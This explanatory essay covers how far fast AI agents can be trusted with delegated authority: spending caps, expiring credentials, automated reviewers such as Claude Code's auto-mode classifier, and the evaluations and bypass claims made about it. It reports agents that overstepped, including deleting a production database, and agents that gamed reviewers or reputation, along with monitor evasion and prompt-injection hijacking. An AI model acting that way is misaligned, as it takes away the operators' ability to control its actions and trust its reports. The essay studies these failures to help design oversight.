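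The limit on non-returnable goods reflects advice in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. It recommends standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it recommends giving an agent access only when needed and for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

The revocation and reporting terms follow *Delegation Rights* (2026), under which a user can end an agent's authority without closing the account it works in. Revocation should also stop pending automated actions. The log should record what the agent did, when, and under which authorisation.

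As with single approvals, a separate program has to enforce all this, since the agent could ignore its instructions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to check each purchase against the user's terms. Such code can handle rules like the refund rule in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which compares a refund's amount, currency and reason with fixed limits and returns a code explaining any refusal. It is harder for such code to tell whether two orders are really one purchase, so that check needs a person or a classifier.

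*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who wrote his limits in capital letters for Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives. Huang interprets this as a series of plausible steps that added up to something nobody had authorised. A simpler lesson is that the database could have been set up to reject any deletion without the investor's signature.

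### How much freedom should the agent have?

Economists have studied a version of this question since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s and 1980s. A principal, here the operator, relies on an agent that knows more than she does but wants something slightly different, and she can't use payments to influence its choices. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) reduce her problem to committing to a set of allowed decisions and letting the agent pick the one it prefers.

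If the laboratory could need an order of any size from 0 to 1, all sizes are equally likely, and 1 is the largest it could need, the operator can set a limit in advance. Only the agent knows the right size, but it always prefers to order b more. The operator's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. When b is at most a half, the best envelope for the operator lets the agent order any amount up to 1 − b.

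With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9. If the right size is below 0.8, the agent orders 0.1 too much. If it is between 0.8 and 1, the agent orders 0.9, which is the average right size in that range, so these orders are too small as often as they are too large. A lower cap would cut too many orders that ought to be large, and a higher one would let through more excess. The capped orders make up a share 2b of the total and have an average squared error of b²/3, so

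expected squared error = (1 − 2b)b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

For b = 0.1, this is 0.0087, compared with 0.01 for complete freedom and 0.083 for a fixed order of one half. Even if asking always produced the right order, the envelope would be better whenever the operator's loss from the delay exceeded 0.0087. Suppose an order that is wrong by the whole range costs the laboratory $1,000. The operator should use the envelope if a check-in costs her more than $8.67, counting both the wait and the manager's time.

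| Agent's bias (b) | Best cap | Expected squared error | Envelope is better if a check-in costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | $2.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | $8.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | $29 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | $54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | $83 |

In the last row, the agent always wants at least 0.5, so it orders exactly 0.5 every time and has no real freedom.

The agent's speed doesn't appear in this comparison because delay is measured by what the operator loses. Speed matters indirectly because a faster agent sends more requests, which lengthens the queue and increases the operator's loss from each check-in.

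A range with a cap isn't always the best envelope. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that if the agent's bias varies strongly enough with the situation, the principal should offer two fixed choices instead. Alonso and Matouschek find that a range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that the classic models assume the operator knows b, which is the bigger problem for AI. Suppose she sets the cap at 0.9 because she thinks b is 0.1, when it is really 0.3. Her expected loss is 0.063 instead of 0.0087. The correct cap of 0.7 would only have reduced it to 0.054, so most of the loss comes from using an envelope with this agent. If a check-in adds 0.03 to her loss, she should have made the agent wait for approval.

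Two other papers assume the principal knows less. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that if large errors hurt her enough relative to small ones, she should give every agent the same cap, whatever biases they might have. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), she knows which situations are possible but not how likely they are. Any fixed rule then amounts to either full freedom or a single permitted decision, and she can do better by granting freedom at random. A fast agent could defeat a random rule by resubmitting the same order until it got a favourable draw, so the program would have to draw only once for each need.

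These models cover one decision at a time, but small biases add up over many decisions. With b = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the average order is 0.08 too large. After a hundred orders, the laboratory has bought the equivalent of eight full-sized orders more than it needed.

A limit on the total can correct this bias well. Suppose the operator drops the cap and gives the agent a total of 50 for the hundred orders, since the average right size is one half. The agent is biased towards making every order 0.1 larger than the right size, but now it can enlarge one only by shrinking another. If it knows all hundred needs in advance and minimises squared errors, it spreads the shortfall evenly, which cancels out its bias. The expected squared error falls to about 0.0008 per order, a tenth of the error under the cap. The remaining error arises because the needs don't add up to exactly 50. An operator who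 misjudged the average need would do worse, but a total works best over many decisions, and a fast agent makes many.

### When the permission runs out

A time limit that is strict for a person can be very loose for a fast agent. A 24-hour permission gives an agent at k = 1,000 about 2.7 subjective years to act, and even an agent at k = 20 gets 20 subjective days. Suppose a purchasing agent goes wrong and places a $500 order every subjective hour, with only one limit in force.

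| Limit | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 240 orders, $120,000 | 24,000 orders, $12 million |
| 200 orders | $100,000 in 20 hours | $100,000 in 12 minutes |
| $30,000 in total | 60 orders in 6 hours | 60 orders in 3.6 minutes |

The time limit is the only one that weakens as the agent gets faster. The limit on the number of orders counts a $5 order and a $2,000 order alike, so an agent trying to do as much as possible before the permission ran out would make every order large. A limit on total spending prevents that, but this kind of limit only works for effects that someone can measure. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores as the agent works. The operator has to choose those scores, and it isn't obvious how many deleted files do as much damage as one misleading email to a customer.

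An agent can keep acting after someone revokes its permission if it still holds a valid credential, the digital pass that lets it act. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares ways to limit this. If the credential expires after 60 seconds, a person making one request a second can make 60 more, while a system making 10,000 a second can make 600,000. In a simulation with 100 operations per time step, an agent carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations before a 60-step credential expired. When a cancellation was sent immediately, the agent still carried out 500, because the message took five steps to arrive. When the credential had to be renewed after every 50 operations, the agent carried out 50.

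That last result follows from the design, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic. A server renews the permission automatically after checking that it is still valid, so the agent doesn't wait for a person. Parakhin puts the extra work at 2 to 10 per cent. But the limit of 50 applies only after someone has revoked the permission. If a manager takes ten minutes to notice a problem, an agent at k = 1,000 has already had about a week of subjective time to act, so the envelope also needs a limit on total effect.

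Limits on numbers and totals can bring back the wait that pre-authorisation was meant to avoid. If a well-behaved agent uses up its 200 orders in 12 minutes, it has to stop until the manager renews the permission. This shouldn't happen often in the laboratory, because it uses gloves at the same rate however fast the agent thinks. A weekly spending limit based on that rate would rarely delay a well-behaved agent but would stop a faulty one within minutes. Software work has no such natural rate, so an agent that writes code a hundred times faster can use up any fixed number of changes a hundred times sooner.

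Expiry by the clock is still useful because prices and staff change in clock time. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. For a brain-like AGI, the operator should also limit how much it thinks under one permission, because by the end of the 24 hours it would have 2.7 more years of learning than when she judged it trustworthy. Muruaga's envelope includes a ceiling on computing costs, which could also limit subjective time.

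### The San Francisco power cut

An envelope's author can't foresee every situation, and a gap in the envelope may affect many agents at once. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

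Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals had gone dark by noon, but requests didn't rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although traffic or other drivers caused some of these, not slow answers.

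CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for the company's global fleet. If all 70 had worked only on the affected area, each would still have had about 12 cars to handle. CBS News also says the cars lost their mobile connection, while Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests. Both could have contributed to the delays.

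This happened because the cars needed help at the same time, which doesn't require fast thinking. An operator who plans for each agent's average number of requests will have too few reviewers when a single event puts hundreds of agents outside their envelopes at once. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Copies of one language model with the same envelope could get stuck in similar ways, for example if a database they all shared failed.

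The cars' behaviour outside the envelope was also part of the problem. A car that waits for an answer in an intersection blocks traffic, so a better rule would be to pull over first, where there is room, and then ask. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.

After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo said in its filing that it now marks areas without power and that this reduces requests for confirmation, which means the cars decide more of these cases alone. Its statements don't make clear whether it also lowered the certainty a car needs before it goes ahead. Better information would reduce requests even if that threshold stayed the same, and an operator should prefer it to a lower threshold because it makes the agent's decisions more accurate as well as faster.

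In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings calls instead for federal rules that would require backup remote staff for major failures. Unlike information about power cuts, spare reviewers can help with an earthquake or another event that nobody has prepared the cars for.

Later events support the case for planning beyond the last failure. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November the state ordered the company off freeways after problems in construction zones. Neither report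 links these problems to the change in confirmation requests. The freeway order is an example of partial revocation because it withdrew permission for one kind of road and left the rest in place.

### Permitted steps, forbidden results

A series of permitted steps can produce a forbidden result, as happened with the invoices copied for an auditor. Muruaga proposes listing combinations of steps that the agent may not complete in one session. The enforcing program records the agent's actions, so after the agent reads a confidential file, the program blocks an external email it would otherwise allow. The laboratory's rule about research files works the same way. *AgentCap* (2026) puts forbidden combinations in the same digital permission as the expiry time and the maximum number of calls.

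Muruaga tested the idea by inserting a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. On the AgentDojo test set, the share of attempts that extracted data fell to zero from between 75 and 100 per cent. Agents also did worse at their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

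The protection covers only the combinations that someone has listed. An operator who permits 20 types of action has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to consider. The protection also depends on an attacker being unable to carry anything from one session to the next, but an always-on agent keeps notes. The agent could summarise a confidential file on Monday and email the summary on Tuesday, when the new session has no record of the file.

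Permissions can add up across grants too. In *AESP* (2026), an agent with several policies may do whatever any one of them permits. This is convenient if the agent has one budget for daily purchases and another for emergencies, but a purchase that exceeds the daily budget can still go through under the emergency one. Delegation has a similar effect. *AgentCap* stops a helper from getting a larger budget than the agent that delegated to it. Under that rule alone, ten helpers could each place the full 200 orders, so the program has to count all their orders against one shared limit.

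### Disputes and steady widening

Words like "consumables" are ambiguous. If the laboratory's stock list includes "pump parts", the agent might decide that a complete $1,900 pump qualifies. *Toward a Science of Intent* recommends requiring more confidence that an action is inside the envelope the more harm it could do. But an agent that loses by waiting has a reason to interpret doubtful terms in its own favour. The operator should therefore treat doubtful cases as outside the envelope rather than let the agent decide.

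Huang gives the example of Amazon engineers who had authorised a tool to help them write code. The tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Nobody had authorised it to judge that this was the right repair. Huang draws on *Intelligent AI Delegation* for the test that an instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task if nobody can formally state the expected result. "Keep four weeks' supply" passes that test, but "improve our purchasing" doesn't.

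An agent can also avoid asking for approval without breaking any rule, by staying inside the envelope. The agent described earlier discounts by 5 per cent per subjective year and waits eight hours for an answer. At k = 1,000, it will ask to buy something outside the envelope only if that item is more than about 5 per cent better than the best permitted choice. At k = 10,000, the item has to be about 60 per cent better. The laboratory would get a series of acceptable purchases and never hear about the better options the agent passed over. A report that listed the rejected alternatives would show them to the manager.

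Everyone involved has a reason to widen the envelope, because the agent waits less and the manager gets fewer interruptions. Claude Code users similarly write broad rules to avoid approval prompts. Suppose the manager finds that she approves nearly every request just above the $2,000 limit, so she raises it by 10 per cent a month. These small increases bring the limit to about $6,300 after a year and $19,700 after two. Her approvals are good evidence about orders slightly over $2,000 but little evidence about orders ten times as large.

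An envelope can widen without anyone deciding to allow more spending. The payments vendor Dakota explains in its documentation that if each payee has its own budget, adding a payee also adds a budget. If the laboratory gave each of its 12 suppliers a limit of $2,500, two new suppliers would raise the possible total from $30,000 to $35,000. Even replacing one supplier with another could raise it, because the new one starts with an unused budget. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

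*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes widening an agent's authority as its reputation improves, but warns that an agent can build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A brain-like AGI could learn to do this over a few days of clock time, and a language-model agent could learn it during training if greater authority were rewarded. An agent's reputation should therefore be based only on tasks hard enough to reveal a problem.

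*AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. The manager shouldn't give this authorisation alone, because she gains from fewer requests. The operator can also make each increase temporary, so the limit returns to $2,000 after a month unless someone argues for the higher figure again.

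## Automated reviewers that answer at the agent's speed

An automated reviewer is a second AI system with authority to approve or refuse the agent's actions. It can judge each action when the agent proposes it, whereas the laboratory manager has to write her envelope before she knows what the agent will try to buy. If the reviewer runs on the same kind of hardware as the agent, it speeds up whenever the agent does. A review that takes ten subjective minutes takes 30 seconds of real time at k = 20 and 0.6 seconds at k = 1,000, but the agent's subjective wait is ten minutes in both cases.

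A person still decides the few actions that the automated reviewer refers to her, and audits a sample of the ones it approved. Suppose the agent proposes one action per subjective minute and the reviewer refers 0.4 per cent of them to her. At k = 20, she gets about five an hour. If each takes her a minute, they take up all her time at k = 250. Without the reviewer, the agent's actions would take up all her time at k = 1.

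### Predicting what a person would approve

In the 2010s, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which make a similar judgement themselves. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. It doesn't have to ask her, so there is no review delay. An automated reviewer is a separate system that makes the estimate and can only veto actions, so the agent can look for ones that will pass.

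Byrnes explains the appeal of Christiano's idea in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (IDA is a training method of Christiano's that Byrnes doubts would work). An agent that maximises the approval it eventually receives could get more approval by deceiving the person who gives it. An approval-directed agent judges a plan to deceive the person by what she thinks of it now, before anyone has deceived her, and she would reject it.

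No person could evaluate every plan an AI agent considers. Byrnes points out that someone going about their day considers several plans a second, and that a useful amount of AGI labour would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model has to stand in for the human overseer, and its judgements may differ from hers. Even an accurate model would share her limits, because she can't rate a plan to use a technique she has never heard of.

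A brain-like AGI might have an internal substitute for human approval. Byrnes's example is a man who is proud of his honesty because he admires someone who values honesty. A plan to fool that person feels bad to him as soon as he thinks of it, even if he is sure it would work. An AGI would have such a reaction at the speed of its own thought, so it would not have to wait at any k. A commenter objected that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it when it diverges from what is good. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

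The designer of an automated reviewer also has to choose whether to predict people's quick approvals or their carefully considered ones. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, so a system that learned to predict their clicks would do the same. Christiano's overseer, who thinks at length, is a better target, but each example requires somebody's careful attention. The reviewer also has to account for how much harm a mistake could do. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a database, a person who knew the outcome would approve it 99 times in 100, so a reviewer that predicted only her most likely answer would let it through.

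### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), it lets the agent read information and edit files inside the project without review, and the user can inspect those edits later. A language model called the classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode also ignores any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands allowed that way would never reach the classifier.

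The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools returned, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Without this context, some commands are harder to judge. If the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular one, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

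More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or stray passwords, and skipping the safeguards on shared systems. An action the agent chooses itself counts as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

The classifier first answers with a single token, yes or no, and leans towards blocking. It reasons about the case at length only if that answer is to block, so most harmless actions get a quick verdict. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary actions, on real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

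| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions) | Overstepping missed (52 cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

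When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and returns to human approval. If no user is available, it ends the run.

A very fast agent soon reaches the limit of twenty blocks and has to wait for a human again. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that does nothing wrong is blocked twenty times in about 5,000 reviewed actions. At one action per subjective minute, this takes about four hours of clock time at k = 20 and five minutes at k = 1,000.

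A higher limit would give a persistent agent more chances to get a dangerous action through. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43 per cent in three attempts and 98 per cent in twenty. The real chances should be lower, because variations on one action are probably not independent.

### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans, it published a comparison of auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same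 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, hardly more than the classifier stopped alone. People blocked only 5 per cent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught.

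Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Fatigue could explain the fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

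Both results come from a company testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which probably made them less careful. But low stakes can't fully explain the 13.6 per cent, because the people in Yan's simulation had nothing real at stake either, and those who judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. They had plain-language descriptions and only 18 prompts. The 13.6 per cent therefore seems specific to one kind of prompt and one kind of work, and better prompts might raise it.

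The session comparison is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so if Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes.

The grading is also a problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade reviews by Claude models, warns that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own. If Anthropic's grader missed the same harms as the classifier, auto mode would look safer than it is.

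### Outside tests and criticism

No independent team appears to have repeated the test with human reviewers. The classifier did much worse in the first independent evaluation. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far.

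Part of the reason was that 37 per cent of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70 per cent of the excessive ones and blocked 32 per cent of the acceptable ones. Auto mode did worst on clean-up jobs, where agents that couldn't find the usual command edited the underlying files directly. Those agents weren't necessarily trying to avoid review, but training that rewards finished work could reinforce an unreviewed route, just as it can reinforce skipping a slow human reviewer.

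Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the harder workload. Anthropic had already warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues also tested the spring version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic cases. On those cases, including some that Anthropic never had access to, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

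Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Even with no permission checks, the attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The result is therefore good evidence about the models but only weak evidence about the reviewer.

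Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. Later the same month, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed he could get past auto mode 80 per cent of the time.

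People who are passed the difficult cases may still approve actions that go beyond the request. In one of Yan's groups, a model sorted the 18 actions and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. The participants approved those seven 46 per cent of the time. Auto mode partly avoids this problem by returning most blocked actions to the agent instead of the user.

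### Errors that last for subjective years

An automated reviewer gives verdicts at machine speed, but the people who correct its standards still work at human speed. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves one action in 10,000, and an auditor reads 480 randomly chosen approvals a day, one a minute for eight hours. On average, she comes across her first error after 21 days. During that time, the agent runs around the clock, taking one action per subjective minute.

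| Speed ratio (k) | Share of approvals audited | Errors before the auditor meets one | Subjective time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 30 | 30 | 7 months |
| 100 | 1 in 300 | 300 | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3,000 | 57 years |

She needs 21 days at every speed because she reads the same number of approvals and the same fraction of them are wrong. The table's figures also depend on her recognising every error she sees. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of them, like Anthropic's testers, she would need about five months, and at k = 1,000 the automated reviewer would have made about 22,000 errors by then.

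Once an error is found, somebody still has to work out the cause, change the reviewer and check that the new version doesn't block good work. Anthropic's March account describes a known fault, in which the classifier accepts weak evidence of the user's consent, and reports that no rewording of the instructions had fixed it without doing more harm than good. Human reviewers also make mistakes for months, but different people make different ones. A single classifier serves a great many users, so one fault can recur wherever the same situation arises.

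Instead of sampling at random, auditors could read the approvals on which a second, different model disagrees. If one in 100 of those were wrong, an auditor would find an error after about 100 minutes of reading. Operators could also test the automated reviewer on thousands of known-bad requests an hour, since it doesn't tire. Both methods find only the kinds of error that the second model or the test's author can recognise. Once operators know of a fault, they can send the affected type of action to a person until the fault is fixed, which brings back the wait for that type alone.

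A language-model reviewer with fixed parameters at least keeps the same standards until someone updates it, so testers can reproduce its faults. A brain-like reviewer that learned on the job might correct a mistake within an hour of clock time. But its standards could also drift over subjective years, in which case the reviewer would have changed by the time an auditor read last week's approvals.

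### Shared blind spots and missing consent

The agent and its reviewer may fail on the same actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation names Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual classifier. If that model is unavailable, the session's own model may take over, and the same model would then propose and judge actions.

If two reviewers each miss 11 per cent of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 1.2 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. In Anthropic's tests, people and a classifier tended to miss the same commands, even though they work very differently. An operator choosing a second reviewer should therefore measure how often both reviewers miss the same action, as well as how often each misses one.

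A user hasn't consented to an action just because a classifier correctly predicts that they would approve it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for it. A user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hadn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history, and a careful colleague would have asked first. According to the documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when its instructions depend on an answer.

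A user can consent to the review procedure instead of to each action. By choosing auto mode, she accepts the automated reviewer's decisions in advance, much as she might approve a set of limits for the agent, though auto mode's limits are less exact. Her consent means less when auto mode is the default and she learns this from a single notice. She also can't consent for other people. An agent that cancels the wrong job on a shared computer may destroy a colleague's work, even if its own user would have approved the action.

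### The alternative is often a tired person

An automated reviewer often replaces a person who clicks through approval prompts or has switched them off. The earlier ask-or-act example, in which an action had a 1 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm, allows a rough comparison of the two. The comparison leaves out good actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks.

| Who decides | Expected value |
|---|---|
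| Nobody; the agent acts alone | 0.89 |
| A person who stops 13.6% of harmful actions, at once | 0.90 |
| A classifier that stops 89% of them, at once | 0.98 |
| A perfect reviewer, at once | 0.99 |
| A perfect reviewer after eight hours, at k = 10,000 with subjective discounting | 0.62 |

The inattentive person adds almost nothing, and the classifier comes close to perfect review. With discounting at 5 per cent per subjective year, the classifier is better than a person who reviews perfectly but takes longer than about 11 subjective weeks to answer, which is just under two hours of real time at k = 1,000. An agent that shares its owner's aims would also rather ask the classifier than act alone, so the delay no longer gives it a reason to bypass review.

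More severe harms reverse the ranking. If the harmful outcome did 1,000 units of damage instead of 10, the 11 per cent that the classifier misses would make the action worse than doing nothing, while approval from a person who made no mistakes would still be worth waiting for. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can write rules that require a person's approval for chosen actions even in auto mode. With only a few such rules, that person is less likely to have just clicked through 50 routine prompts.
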